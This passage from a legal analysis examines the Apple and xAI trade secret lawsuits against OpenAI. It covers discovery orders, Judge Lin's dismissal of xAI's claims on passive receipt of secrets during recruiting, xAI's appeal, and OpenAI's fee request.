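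Fraiture's alleged copying was a month before his first day at OpenAI. Liu was already developing hardware at OpenAI when he allegedly acted, so OpenAI cannot argue that his conduct came before his employment. Apple would still have to show that he acted within the scope of his job and at least partly for OpenAI's benefit, and its allegations on those points are vaguer. It said in general terms that its secrets informed Liu's work, and its most concrete example of use is that he chose confidential material for Peng to study before her OpenAI interview.

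**The exit document.** Apple has an internal guide for managers, marked "Need to Know", on what to do when an employee leaves, including the security checks. Tan and his colleagues allegedly gave it to recruits before the recruits resigned. The guide refers to the confidentiality agreements that Apple's employees sign, so Beck Reed Riden notes that Apple argued OpenAI cannot claim it didn't know about them.

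The guide is good evidence that people at OpenAI knew about the duty of secrecy, but weaker evidence that they knew a given file or part was a trade secret. Recruits may have had ordinary reasons to want to know what would happen when they resigned, though that does not explain why OpenAI was circulating a competitor's confidential document.

**Use through a supplier.** Apple alleged that OpenAI, directly or through io, got one of Apple's partners to carry out a secret metal-finishing process for it by misleading the partner into thinking that Apple had agreed. If that is true, OpenAI itself used the secret, and did so through misrepresentation, which the DTSA lists as an improper means. xAI alleged nothing similar. OpenAI could object that Apple's allegation is too vague, though, because Apple did not name the partner or say when the work took place.

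Apple could learn about the metal finishing because the partner dealt with both companies, much as a supplier's email had alerted Waymo. Most of its other facts came from messages that people had left on Apple-issued laptops and other work devices. If OpenAI is right that xAI had its staff use personal messaging apps on their own devices, many similar messages would never have been on equipment that xAI could search. Apple also took longer to sue. Its lawyers were writing to people about retained files in February, and it filed its complaint in July.

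### How OpenAI answered Apple

OpenAI first told Fortune (2026) that it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". In August it moved to dismiss the suit, arguing that Apple had neither shown that it owned a protectable secret nor plausibly alleged misappropriation by any defendant (Reuters, *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit*, 2026). It has also accused Apple of treating ordinary job interviews as theft. Beck Reed Riden expects OpenAI to rely on *Hooked Media*, the precedent that Apple won when it was the hiring company.

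OpenAI's fullest reply was a blog post, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), which said that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. The post also included messages in which former colleagues at Apple asked Liu, after he had left, to help them find files and recall design decisions. On 5 March, when Liu explained where to look for a file, another person on the thread called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to leave the thread. OpenAI blamed Liu's continued access on Apple, which it said often fails to end people's access when they leave.

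The messages may explain why Liu was still thinking about Apple's files, but they do not obviously explain dozens of downloads. They could still hurt Apple, because a company whose engineers discuss confidential designs with a competitor's employee will find it harder to show that it took reasonable steps to keep those designs secret.

The companies also disagree about whether Apple warned OpenAI. Apple said in its complaint that it wrote to OpenAI in February and never heard back. A warning would help show that OpenAI had reason to know about a problem. OpenAI replied that Apple's outside lawyer had emailed the wrong person, and it published the correspondence. The lawyer did make an embarrassing mistake in one email, thanking OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, for a phone call he had actually had with a former Apple employee named Wang. But the next day he described only that email as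 a mistake. He stood by one he had sent Chang 13 minutes earlier, with the subject line "Former Apple Employees at OpenAI Retaining Non-public, Confidential, and Proprietary Information". OpenAI's better argument is that, by its account, Apple never raised the specific claims it later sued over.

### The October orders and the state of the case

Apple asked for a preliminary injunction on 3 August, as Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reported. It now believes that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

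On 13 October Judge Davila gave Apple some of the early discovery it wanted. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) describes the order. The defendants had 14 days, or five for material they had already collected, to hand over:

- copies of devices that their forensic experts had already made
- guides, scripts and presentations for interviewing Apple candidates for OpenAI's hardware group
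- Liu's conversations with Peng since January on LINE, a messaging app

Davila also let Apple question Liu, Tan and Peng under oath. He refused to order early production of all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, and he postponed several requests because Apple had defined them too loosely. He thought OpenAI's objection that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files was "not entirely frivolous".

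Apple's expert concluded that Liu had used a file containing an Apple trade secret in March 2026. The defendants' expert found no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform, but that finding did not rule out other uses. Davila did not choose between the experts, but he took seriously the risk that logs and similar traces would disappear. In 2020, he had ruled against AllRide without a trial in *WeRide* because it had destroyed so much evidence.

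xAI never got discovery from OpenAI. Interview guides would have been especially useful to it, because they might have shown whether OpenAI's staff were trying to get at xAI's methods or only testing its engineers.

At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction that would stop former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less keen on Apple's proposal to inspect every device that held its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* that OpenAI had already agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have the devices of 14 employees copied for examination.

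Hours before the hearing, OpenAI told the court that a former employee who had returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and possibly countersue. Apple replied that it had found nothing to support the accusation.

Later in October the judge ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruiting and its employees' devices, as AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported. He also set the trial for 19 July 2027, according to Sellers's *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle* (2026).

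No court appears to have ruled yet that Apple's complaint is sufficient. OpenAI's motion to dismiss was still pending at the October hearing, and allowing early discovery or setting a trial date does not decide it. An injunction would come closer to such a ruling, because a judge ordinarily grants one only if the plaintiff is likely to win or has at least raised serious questions. But Davila could base an injunction on what Liu or Tan did and decide later whether OpenAI itself is liable. The table therefore compares what the two companies alleged, and a court may still find that Apple did not allege enough.

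| Element | xAI's first amended complaint (October 2025) | Apple's complaint (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Source code, and secrets in Li's interview presentation | Five categories of hardware secrets, including circuit-board testing and metal finishing |
| Improper taking | Li and Fraiture copied code around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers | Liu downloaded dozens of files while working at OpenAI; others emailed files to themselves as they left |
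| Inducement by the company | Signal messages, a cloud link and "nw!", but no request for secrets | Requests to bring parts, prototypes and design files to interviews |
| The company's knowledge | No facts showing that OpenAI knew Li was revealing a secret | Tan and colleagues circulated a guide that mentions Apple's confidentiality agreements, and used internal code names |
| Acquisition by the company | Li's presentation | Parts and answers from candidates at interviews |
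| Use by an employee in the new job | None; Fraiture had a similar role | Liu prepared a recruit with Apple's files, and drew on its secrets in his hardware work |
| The company's own use | None | A partner of Apple's carried out a secret metal-finishing process for OpenAI |
| Defendants | OpenAI only | OpenAI, io Products, Tan and Liu |
| Ruling on the complaint | Lin dismissed it in February 2026, with leave to amend | Apparently none yet |

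## What did xAI add in March 2026, and why did the judge dismiss the case again?

Judge Lin's February order dismissed xAI's first complaint and gave it three weeks to file a corrected one. xAI asked her to pause the case for six months before it had to file, so that it could investigate and strengthen its claims. Apple, by contrast, spent months collecting messages and files before it sued OpenAI.

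Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused it on 9 March. Her reason, quoted by Beck Reed Riden, was that a plaintiff must investigate the facts "before filing suit, not after".

xAI had chosen when to sue. The DTSA gives the owner of a secret three years to sue, counted from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have. xAI could have used some of that time to question its remaining staff and search its own systems. A pause would also have left OpenAI facing a lawsuit for another six months when there was no valid claim in it.

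### The second amended complaint

The complaint xAI filed later in March was much narrower. Its theory had begun with eight departures and, by Beck Reed Riden's account, was eventually reduced to one event. xAI alleged that Xuechen Li had revealed its reinforcement learning and post-training techniques for Grok 4 in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Post-training is the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Reinforcement learning, one of the main methods, rewards the model for good answers, and AI companies use it heavily to improve reasoning.

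xAI now had more to say about the presentation itself. The first slide included the words "confidential material", according to heise's *AI secrets*, a report by the German technology news site, and an xAI employee said that other slides contained trade secrets. In October, OpenAI had complained that xAI could not name a single secret in the presentation, so this was progress.

xAI also gave OpenAI a motive. It said OpenAI was "lagging" in the techniques that Li understood and knew that its next update to ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. A motive like this is weak evidence. A company that has fallen behind in reinforcement learning has every reason to hire an engineer who is good at it, whether or not it wants his employer's secrets.

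OpenAI moved to dismiss again on 31 March. It argued that the new text concerned Li and the finance executive, not "OpenAI's conduct", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI moves for dismissal of x.Ai's amended US claim of trade secret* (2026). Li has denied wrongdoing.

### Which gaps xAI tried to fill

In February, Lin had found a gap in every theory of OpenAI's liability. In March, xAI tried to fix some of these gaps but not others.

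| What was thin or missing in February | What xAI offered in March |
|---|---|
| Detail about the secrets that Li allegedly revealed | Training techniques for Grok 4, on slides that an xAI employee said contained trade secrets |
| OpenAI's knowledge that it was hearing a secret | The words "confidential material" on the first slide |
| Encouragement by OpenAI | A motive, questions about Li's past projects, and OpenAI's continued interest in him |
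| Acquisition by OpenAI | Li's presentation again, in more detail |
| Disclosure or use by OpenAI | Nothing |
| Use by a former xAI employee at OpenAI | Nothing about Li, who never worked there |

Focusing on the presentation made sense, because it was the only time xAI alleged that its secrets had reached OpenAI. But because Li never worked at OpenAI, this focus meant xAI could argue only that OpenAI was directly liable. xAI apparently still had no facts showing that Fraiture had used its code at OpenAI.

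xAI therefore had to show that OpenAI had encouraged Li to reveal secrets, or that it had wrongfully acquired them by listening to him. Lin rejected both arguments on 15 June.

### Asking a candidate about past work

xAI's case for encouragement rested on things that OpenAI did while it was recruiting Li. It had asked him about past projects and considered where in the company he would fit best. Lin regarded these as "routine" parts of hiring, Bloomberg Law reported. If they counted as inducement, she wrote, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

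Judge Lin's concern is that a company can hardly choose between engineers without asking what they have built, and an engineer who has spent his career at competitors has mostly built things for them. If asking were itself suspicious, companies would be safest asking nothing or not hiring from competitors at all, and California law tries to prevent the latter.

The concern does not cover every interview question. A candidate can answer "What did you work on last year?" by describing his experience without giving away a secret. "Which reward settings did you use for Grok 4?" is a request for specific information that xAI may well have kept secret, and an interviewer would have trouble calling it routine. xAI needed to describe a specific question like that one, but it described only general questions about candidates' work.

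Beck Reed Riden explains that staying interested in Li could count as encouragement only if OpenAI realised, or should have realised, that he had given away trade secrets. If the interviewers had recognised a secret on his slides and kept pursuing him, Li might have concluded that OpenAI would welcome more. That would also have linked the presentation to the alleged upload of source code, which came later. But if the interviewers had noticed nothing improper, they were simply pursuing an engineer who had interviewed well.

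### The slide marked "confidential"

So xAI had to show what OpenAI's engineers understood, and it tried to do this with the marking on the first slide. Beck Reed Riden sets out the three inferences that it needed:

1. **The engineers saw or heard the marking.** Li would have had to display the slide or read it aloud. By heise's account, xAI did not even allege that he had used the slides during the application process.
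2. **They took "confidential" to mean confidential to xAI.** Li had signed a nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI as part of his application, so the word could have referred to his promise to keep the recruitment process private.
3. **They understood that the material was a trade secret.** Companies treat plenty of internal information as sensitive although it falls short of a trade secret.

xAI's best argument was on the second point. An engineer who still works for xAI and puts "confidential" at the front of slides about his work is probably thinking of xAI, and an interviewer might well wonder whether he should be showing them. The DTSA also requires only "reason to know", so xAI did not have to prove that anyone had drawn the right conclusion.

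The third inference is much harder to draw. Businesses mark salary tables, meeting notes and draft press releases "confidential". The xAI employee who found secrets on the slides knew what xAI had kept secret, which an engineer at OpenAI would not know.

The first inference should have been the easiest, but it may have been the worst for xAI. The slides show only what a candidate prepared. He may have shown all of them, skipped half, or talked without them. To establish which, xAI needed an account from someone who was there, a recording of the session, or a message about it.

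These inferences also depend on one another, so the argument as a whole is weaker than any single step. At the February hearing, xAI's lawyers had argued that small facts add up. They can when each independently supports the same conclusion, but this argument fails if any one of its three inferences is wrong. If each had a 60 percent chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones were, the chance that all three were right would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. Judges don't do this arithmetic, and a plaintiff may plead a claim that is less likely than not, but the example shows why an argument can look reasonable at each step and still be weak overall.

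### The rule in *In re Century Aluminum*

Every step in xAI's argument had an innocent explanation. Beck Reed Riden reports that Lin assessed those steps under *In re Century Aluminum*, a case in which shareholders could not trace their shares to a particular offering.

The aluminium company had offered 24.5 million new shares when more than 49 million were already on the market, and brokers generally do not track which shares are new.

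One shareholder, Peter Abrams, alleged that he had told his broker to buy in the new offering, and that the broker had bought through Citigroup, which was in a joint venture with one of the banks selling the new shares. The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Century Aluminum Company Securities Litigation* (Watford, 2013) that even these fairly strong allegations were not enough, because Citigroup could have filled the order with old shares it already held. Abrams might have succeeded if he had alleged that Citigroup held only new shares.

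The marking on Li's slide was a little like Abrams's instruction to his broker. It fitted the plaintiff's account and suggested how the misconduct might have happened, but it did not rule out the other explanation. xAI could have reduced the doubt by pleading one more fact. If the slide had read "xAI confidential, do not share", the explanation about Li's agreement with OpenAI would have been hard to defend. An email from an interviewer asking how a technique on the fourth slide worked would have shown that someone at OpenAI had seen the slides.

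How well the precedent fits is arguable. About two thirds of the aluminium company's shares were old, so a shareholder with no other information more probably held an old share than a new one. We can't count the possible readings of "confidential" to work out which is more likely. Watford also wrote that the detail a plaintiff needs will vary with the context, and his case involved a kind of tracing that courts have long described as often impossible. xAI could argue that how an engineer reads a plain English word is a matter of common sense, and that common sense favours xAI on the second inference. I expect that argument to fail because it doesn't address the first and third inferences.

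xAI would also find it difficult to escape the rule by relying on *Starr v. Baca*, the jail case in which the Ninth Circuit took a more generous line. The judges who decided *Century Aluminum* amended their opinion three months later. In the amended version, the Ninth Circuit's *In re Century Aluminum Co. Securities Litigation* (2013), they added a paragraph stating that their holding was consistent with *Starr*.

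### Why receiving a secret was not enough

According to heise's account of the June order, the claim would have failed even if OpenAI's engineers had seen the slide and understood that Li was giving away xAI's secrets.

Lin dismissed the complaint again because it did not adequately allege that OpenAI had acquired a trade secret. xAI did not allege that OpenAI had disclosed or used what Li presented, so its claim depended on acquisition. Lin held that acquiring a secret takes active conduct, Beck Reed Riden reports, and xAI had alleged only that OpenAI passively received what Li chose to present.

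The DTSA does not define "acquisition". Beck Reed Riden traces Lin's reasoning to a California case about CUTSA. Silvaco made software for designing electronic circuits. It accused a competitor of putting stolen source code into a rival program and won a judgment against that competitor. Silvaco then sued the competitor's customers, including Intel, which had bought and run the finished program but had never possessed the source code.

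Rushing (2010) wrote the California Court of Appeal's opinion in Intel's favour in *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel Corp*. He compared the source code to a recipe and the finished program to a pie. A baker uses the recipe, but a diner who eats the pie does not, even if he has heard that the baker stole the recipe. Rushing also consulted the Oxford English Dictionary on the meaning of "acquire" and concluded that the word "implies more than passive reception". People do not ordinarily acquire things inadvertently, and the legislature could have written "receive" if it had meant that. Someone who passively receives a secret, and neither discloses nor uses it, would therefore not be guilty of misappropriation.

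In a second case, *Business Solutions v. Ganatra* (2020), a federal trial court in the Central District of California stated the rule more directly. It held that a person acquires a secret by actively seeking ownership or control of it, not as "merely a passive recipient". Beck Reed Riden quotes the passage.

Both authorities deserve respect, but neither settles the question for a federal appeal court. *Ganatra* is another trial judge's ruling. The passage in *Silvaco* was not necessary to the result, because Intel never had the source code in any sense, and Rushing said the court did not need to decide the outer limits of acquisition. He was also thinking of people who acquire a secret inadvertently, and a company that knows exactly what it is hearing is in a different position.

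The wording of the DTSA gives Lin some support. The statute makes it wrongful in some circumstances to disclose or use a secret learned by accident or mistake, but not to learn it that way. This also makes practical sense, because if hearing a secret were enough for liability, a candidate could expose a company to a lawsuit by blurting one out in an interview before anyone could stop him. Beck Reed Riden adds that liability for passive receipt comes close to liability for mere possession.

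The statute's knowledge requirement already protects an interviewer who doesn't know he is hearing a secret, which weakens the practical argument. Also requiring active conduct matters most for an interviewer who does know and lets the candidate continue, and it is less obvious why the law should protect him.

One answer is that an engineer who hears a trade secret is still not allowed to use it. If an engineer had left Li's presentation and tried one of xAI's secret techniques on an OpenAI model, knowing where it came from, that would have counted as use, and OpenAI could have been liable. This is a reasonable compromise for a stolen file, since the company can delete the file and search its systems for copies. It works less well for a training method explained aloud, because an engineer cannot easily forget a good idea, and xAI would be unlikely to discover that he had used it.

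xAI could also object that OpenAI was not passive, since Li was presenting to it as part of a recruiting process that OpenAI ran. This is where the two halves of the June ruling meet. If OpenAI was asking only about Li's experience, it was not seeking xAI's secrets, and any secret that he volunteered came to it unasked. Had xAI shown that the questions were aimed at secrets, OpenAI's conduct would have been active, and the same fact would have helped to show inducement.

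The ruling leaves some uncertainty about when receiving a file becomes acquiring it. If a new employee emails his manager a competitor's source code without being asked, and the manager deletes it, the manager has only received it. Saving it to a team folder would bring it under the company's control, which seems much closer to acquiring it. After June, a plaintiff in Lin's court would be wise to allege that the manager knew where the file came from and either asked for it or took some step to keep it.

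### Why Lin refused another amendment

Judges usually let a plaintiff correct a complaint at least once, and have more freedom to refuse further changes after that. Lin had told xAI in February what was missing from its complaint. Daily Journal's *OpenAI defeats xAI trade secrets case over recruiting presentation* (2026) quotes her conclusion that xAI had "failed to cure the deficiencies".

xAI asked for six months again, this time to prepare a further complaint. It hoped that its separate lawsuit against Li would produce new evidence against OpenAI, according to heise. Lin gave much the same answer as in March: xAI should have obtained its evidence before it sued.

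The hope had some basis. In the case against Li, xAI could demand his documents, question him under oath, and ask the court to order outsiders such as OpenAI to produce relevant records. But Li was under criminal investigation and could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him, even in a civil case, so six months might have produced very little.

The holding on passive receipt also made another attempt look less promising. Even if better evidence about the slides had shown that OpenAI's engineers knew what they were hearing, xAI would still have lost, because it needed evidence that OpenAI had sought, disclosed or used the secrets. More than nine months after suing Li, xAI could tell Lin only that such evidence might turn up.

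## Does the ruling ask too much of companies that suspect theft?

xAI says it does. It filed a notice of appeal on 13 July 2026, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported, and its opening brief followed on 24 August. In that brief, which MLex summarised, xAI told the Ninth Circuit that Judge Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" for trade secret complaints and given "bad actors" a "roadmap" for escaping liability.

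Lin's view that a company can knowingly listen to a secret without acquiring it is open to real doubt. Her requirement that xAI allege facts about OpenAI's own conduct is easier to defend, because xAI could have looked for some of those facts without OpenAI's help.

### The appeal

xAI argues that Lin misapplied the DTSA. That presumably covers her reading of "acquisition", which rests on decisions that do not bind the Ninth Circuit.

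xAI also argues that she improperly discounted corroborating allegations from former xAI employees, which recalls the "whole gestalt" argument that Atkins reported from the February hearing. Other recruits' experiences could help xAI if they concerned OpenAI's behaviour. If three engineers had said that OpenAI's interviewers pressed them for Grok's training methods, it would be more likely that someone had pressed Li too. Three engineers who kept old files would add nothing on that point. The appeal also concerns the March complaint, which had narrowed to Li's presentation, so xAI cannot easily fall back on facts it left out of that version.

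xAI's original complaint had a more sinister account of Li's recruitment. It alleged that OpenAI was "unsatisfied" with his presentation and "strung Li along" for more than a week, until he took the source code, and only then offered him a job. If so, the delay could itself have been a form of pressure. In its October motion, OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the company turned the passage around, calling it inconsistent with the claim that the presentation had handed over xAI's secrets. An interviewer might hear one secret and hold out for more, but xAI needed some fact to show that this was happening.

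As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have filed a public answer to xAI's brief. It will probably repeat what it told Lin. In its October motion, it relied on a sentence in *Twombly* that requires facts raising "a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence" of the wrong. It also cited *CleanFish v. Sims* (2020), in which a supplier stayed in continuous contact with a man who still worked for the plaintiff and later started a competing business. The court held that the contact had an innocent explanation and so did not show that the supplier knew about any theft.

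The Ninth Circuit reviews this kind of dismissal afresh. Its judges will read the complaint for themselves and owe no deference to Lin's view of whether it states a claim. They can:

- affirm, for her reasons or for others that the record supports
- reverse, which would send the case back to her and probably open discovery
- agree that the complaint is inadequate but give xAI another chance to amend it

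Even a full reversal would establish only that xAI had alleged enough. The Ninth Circuit could also affirm without addressing passive receipt, because Lin's separate finding about what OpenAI's engineers knew is enough to defeat the claim. The court does not appear to have ruled yet, and civil appeals there often take more than a year.

### Evidence that only the defendant has

xAI's lawyers told Lin in February that they could not expect to have evidence of OpenAI urging the copying until discovery. This is the best objection to her ruling. An outsider cannot hear what a recruiter says on the phone or search a competitor's systems for its own code. A careful thief also leaves less for the victim to put in a complaint, so a demand for specific facts is hardest on companies whose secrets went to someone competent.

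For example, OpenAI argued in its October motion that to treat the engineers' pay as a reward for theft, xAI had to allege that OpenAI paid them more than they would have been worth to it without stolen secrets. Only OpenAI could know that value. xAI could at most have compared the offers with the market.

Some plaintiffs get past this difficulty by luck, but a legal system that depended on luck would miss a good deal of theft. Waymo received a supplier's misdirected email. In *Valeo v. Nvidia*, an engineer who had left Valeo for Nvidia accidentally showed Valeo's source code on his screen during a video call with Valeo.

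The law makes some allowance for this. In *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), a woman alleged that a police detective had intimidated a defence witness before her trial. The Ninth Circuit said that a plaintiff may plead on information and belief when the facts are peculiarly within the defendant's possession, or when the belief rests on facts that make the accusation plausible. OpenAI's motion quoted only the second half of that rule, using a later case's statement that allegations must be "based on factual information that makes the inference of culpability plausible". xAI can fairly point to the first half, but if that were enough by itself, almost any plaintiff could get discovery by accusing a company of something secret.

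Courts worry about that because the cost of discovery can push defendants into settling even weak cases, as the Supreme Court reasoned in *Twombly*. Discovery between competitors also exposes one company's work to the other. Judges can reduce that danger, but not remove it, by restricting sensitive documents to outside lawyers and experts. Engineers often move between AI companies, and some will keep files they should have returned. If that were enough to start discovery, each company could examine its competitors' recruiting almost whenever it liked.

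The objection is also weaker for inducement than for use. An employee who is asked to take secrets still works for the plaintiff when he receives the request, so his messages may still be on a company laptop, and colleagues who turned the recruiter down can describe what she asked them. Use happens at the new employer, where the plaintiff has no such access, and a stolen training method is especially hard to detect from outside.

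Fraiture is therefore a better example for xAI than Li. He allegedly copied source code and then went to work for OpenAI, whose records might be the only place to learn whether he used it. A judge who found this suspicious could order much less than full discovery, such as a search of his work laptop for the copied files. Federal judges can allow limited discovery early if there is good reason, and Judge Davila did so for Apple while OpenAI's motion to dismiss was still pending.

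xAI may have passed up an even cheaper check if, as OpenAI says, it ignored OpenAI's offer to look for the missing information. It had no reason to trust such a search completely. Still, a list of the copied files would have cost it little, and a refusal to search for them would have given it a fact about OpenAI's own conduct to put in its complaint.

### Suing the engineer first

Suits against a recruit's new employer can also discourage people from changing jobs. OpenAI argued in its October motion that xAI's claims were meant to "intimidate current and former xAI employees", and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Musk’s xAI Filed Secrets Suit to ‘Bully’ Ex-Workers* (2025) reported a similar accusation. Whatever xAI intended, an engineer thinking of leaving might notice that xAI named people in its first complaint without alleging that they had done anything beyond taking a job at OpenAI.

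It is hard to say how much such suits deter people. Companies filed 1,552 new federal trade secret cases in 2025, about 20 percent more than in 2024 and the most since the DTSA took effect, according to figures from the legal analytics company Lex Machina that Beck Reed Riden cites. In 2024, Giri, Dang and McKiernan found that the apparent link between California's ban on noncompete agreements and trade secret suits fades once population is taken into account. Theirs is the only study to test directly whether the ban drives employers there to file such suits instead, as many lawyers assume. None of these figures shows how many engineers stayed in a job because they feared a lawsuit.

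An employer that wants to avoid burdening innocent recruits can start by suing the person it has evidence against. xAI did this with Li. It sought an emergency order to keep him from joining OpenAI (Daily Journal, *xAI seeks emergency order blocking ex-engineer from joining OpenAI*, 2025) and had a restraining order five days after suing him. A suit against the individual also lets the old employer demand records from the new one without accusing it of anything.

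This advice conflicts somewhat with the concern about job changes, because most engineers would be far more frightened of a lawsuit against themselves than of one against OpenAI, which can afford the lawyers. Suing the individual is still the narrower step if the employer sues only people it can show took something, but it may not produce much evidence. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, and may refuse to answer questions because of the criminal investigation.

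xAI's real mistake was probably one of timing. It sued OpenAI 27 days after it sued Li, although the DTSA allows three years. Now that Lin has dismissed the case for good, a damning message that turned up in Li's case would not simply let xAI sue again over the same events. xAI could ask Lin to reopen the judgment because of new evidence, but the federal rules allow that only within a year, and only for evidence that reasonable diligence would not have uncovered in time. Had it waited, it could have put the message in its first complaint against OpenAI.

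Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reported that OpenAI asked for time to investigate before bringing counterclaims against Apple. Lin likewise expected xAI to investigate before bringing its claims. Waiting is easier for OpenAI, though, because it is already in that lawsuit and can use discovery there.

### When an interviewer welcomes a secret

Lin's ruling on passive receipt raises a different problem, because more evidence might not help a company that suspects theft. In a hypothetical interview, a candidate starts explaining a competitor's secret training method. The interviewer realises what it is and listens for half an hour without taking notes or asking questions. The company hires the candidate the next day.

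If the interviewer had said "go on" or asked about the next slide, the candidate's old employer would have a good argument that the interviewer was seeking the secret. That could make the acquisition active and also count as encouragement. Even "this is exactly what we need" might be enough if the candidate then revealed more, but if the candidate had already finished, the praise came too late to induce any disclosure.

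So the gap is fairly small, covering an interviewer who knows he is hearing trade secrets and says nothing to draw out more. But a company could exploit it deliberately by inviting candidates to present their recent work, training its interviewers to stay quiet, and hiring the people who reveal the most. Later candidates would hear what had impressed the panel. A court might eventually see that practice as encouragement, but the old employer would first have to discover it. xAI's warning about a "roadmap" is most convincing for this kind of scheme.

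In law, much of the gap closes if the company later uses the secret, because knowing use is misappropriation even if the company received the secret passively. But the former employer would need facts showing such use. According to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, federal courts in the Ninth Circuit will not infer use merely because an employee moved to a similar role.

Some valuable uses of a trade secret leave almost no evidence. Suppose the candidate reveals that his old company spent four months on a promising technique and it failed. The interviewer's team then drops its own plan to try the technique. This saves months of work and a great deal of computing, but it produces no copied code or new feature for the old company to find. Information about what does not work can be a trade secret, but to prove that the team used it, the old company would have to prove why the team dropped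 its plan.

The DTSA also lets a court bar a company from using a trade secret when there is a real threat that it will. That could help an employer who learns about the interview quickly, but most employers will never learn about it.

If knowingly accepting a trade secret counted as acquiring it, the statute would cover an interviewer who silently lets a candidate reveal one, and its knowledge requirement would still protect innocent interviewers. An interviewer who realised halfway through could protect his company by stopping the candidate. But judges would have to decide how quickly he should have realised, and companies might ask candidates less about their work. Those drawbacks seem acceptable if courts take the knowledge requirement seriously. xAI's complaint would still have failed under this rule because it did not adequately plead knowledge either.

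### OpenAI's demand for $1,041,859.90

On the day xAI gave notice of its appeal, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of OpenAI's legal fees. Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that xAI sued to discourage employees from joining a competitor rather than to protect legitimate secrets.

In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers. Under the DTSA, however, a court may award the winner reasonable fees if the other side brought a misappropriation claim in bad faith (18 U.S.C. § 1836(b)(3)(D)). California Civil Code § 3426.4, part of CUTSA, has a similar rule. OpenAI relied on both. The California provision fits less well because xAI never sued under CUTSA, but the federal one would be enough for a fee award.

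OpenAI had prepared for this as early as its October 2025 answer. In the last of its fourteen affirmative defences, which Mondaq quotes, OpenAI called xAI's claims "frivolous, unreasonable, and brought in bad faith" and invoked the same federal provision.

The test for bad faith comes from California cases and has two parts:

1. **Objective speciousness.** The claim may look respectable on the surface, but there was no evidence to support it.
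2. **Subjective bad faith.** The plaintiff brought or continued the case for an improper purpose, such as hurting a competitor, or knew that it had no merit.

A judge can infer an improper motive from circumstances, because plaintiffs rarely announce one. The DTSA expressly allows circumstantial evidence of bad faith. xAI had asked Lin to infer OpenAI's misconduct from the circumstances of its recruiting, and OpenAI now wanted her to infer xAI's motive in a similar way.

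On speciousness, OpenAI pointed to Lin's finding that xAI's allegations "at most" described passive receipt. On motive, Beck Reed Riden lists four pieces of evidence:

- Before the suit, OpenAI wrote to xAI, explained that there was no evidence against it, and asked what facts xAI had. xAI sued instead of engaging.
- Musk tweeted about the lawsuit before xAI had served it on OpenAI or given OpenAI's lawyers a copy. OpenAI said this showed that "the public message was more important than the actual litigation".
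- After losing in February, xAI asked for six months to look for evidence it should already have had.
- xAI then filed another complaint with what OpenAI regarded as the same rejected theory.

Musk's tweet is weak evidence, since companies with good claims also like publicity. The request for more time helps OpenAI more, because it suggests that xAI knew its case was weak, but it also fits a plaintiff that honestly believed OpenAI was responsible and had not yet found the proof. The unanswered letters are probably the most damaging to xAI, if OpenAI describes them accurately, because a company worried about its source code would ordinarily want to know whether a competitor had it.

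In two California cases, courts made companies that had sued over trade secrets in bad faith pay the defendants' legal costs. In *FLIR Systems v. Parrish* (2009), FLIR sued two former officers who were planning a competing business, claiming they would misuse its secrets. The trial judge found that FLIR had really wanted to stop the competition, and the Court of Appeal upheld an award of about $1.6 million. In *SASCO v. Rosendin Electric* (2012), SASCO could show little more than that its employees had gone to a competitor. The court held that such speculation was not evidence and upheld an award of about $485,000.

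xAI was in a better position than either plaintiff in one respect. It had evidence that Li had taken its code, and Lin herself had found that evidence good enough for a restraining order. OpenAI can reply that the fee question concerns the claim against OpenAI, for which Li's conduct was never enough. But xAI lost on the pleadings, so no court has examined what evidence it had. Part of its claim also depended on whether passive receipt counts as acquisition, which the Ninth Circuit apparently has not decided. A plaintiff does not act in bad faith merely by losing an unsettled legal argument. Two defeats do not prove bad faith either, as The Next Web points out.

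OpenAI said it had kept its request low by leaving out several people who worked on the case and all of its investigation before the suit. Its partners charged up to $1,573 an hour. At that rate, the amount requested would pay for about 660 hours, though junior lawyers cost less. A million dollars matters little to xAI, which had offered larger sums to keep individual engineers. A small start-up that suspected a large competitor of theft would have to take the risk of such a bill much more seriously.

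As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports that xAI has opposed the motion or that Lin has ruled on it. Lin can rule while the appeal is pending or wait for the Ninth Circuit. If the Ninth Circuit revives the case, OpenAI will no longer be the winner and will have no basis for collecting these fees unless it wins again.
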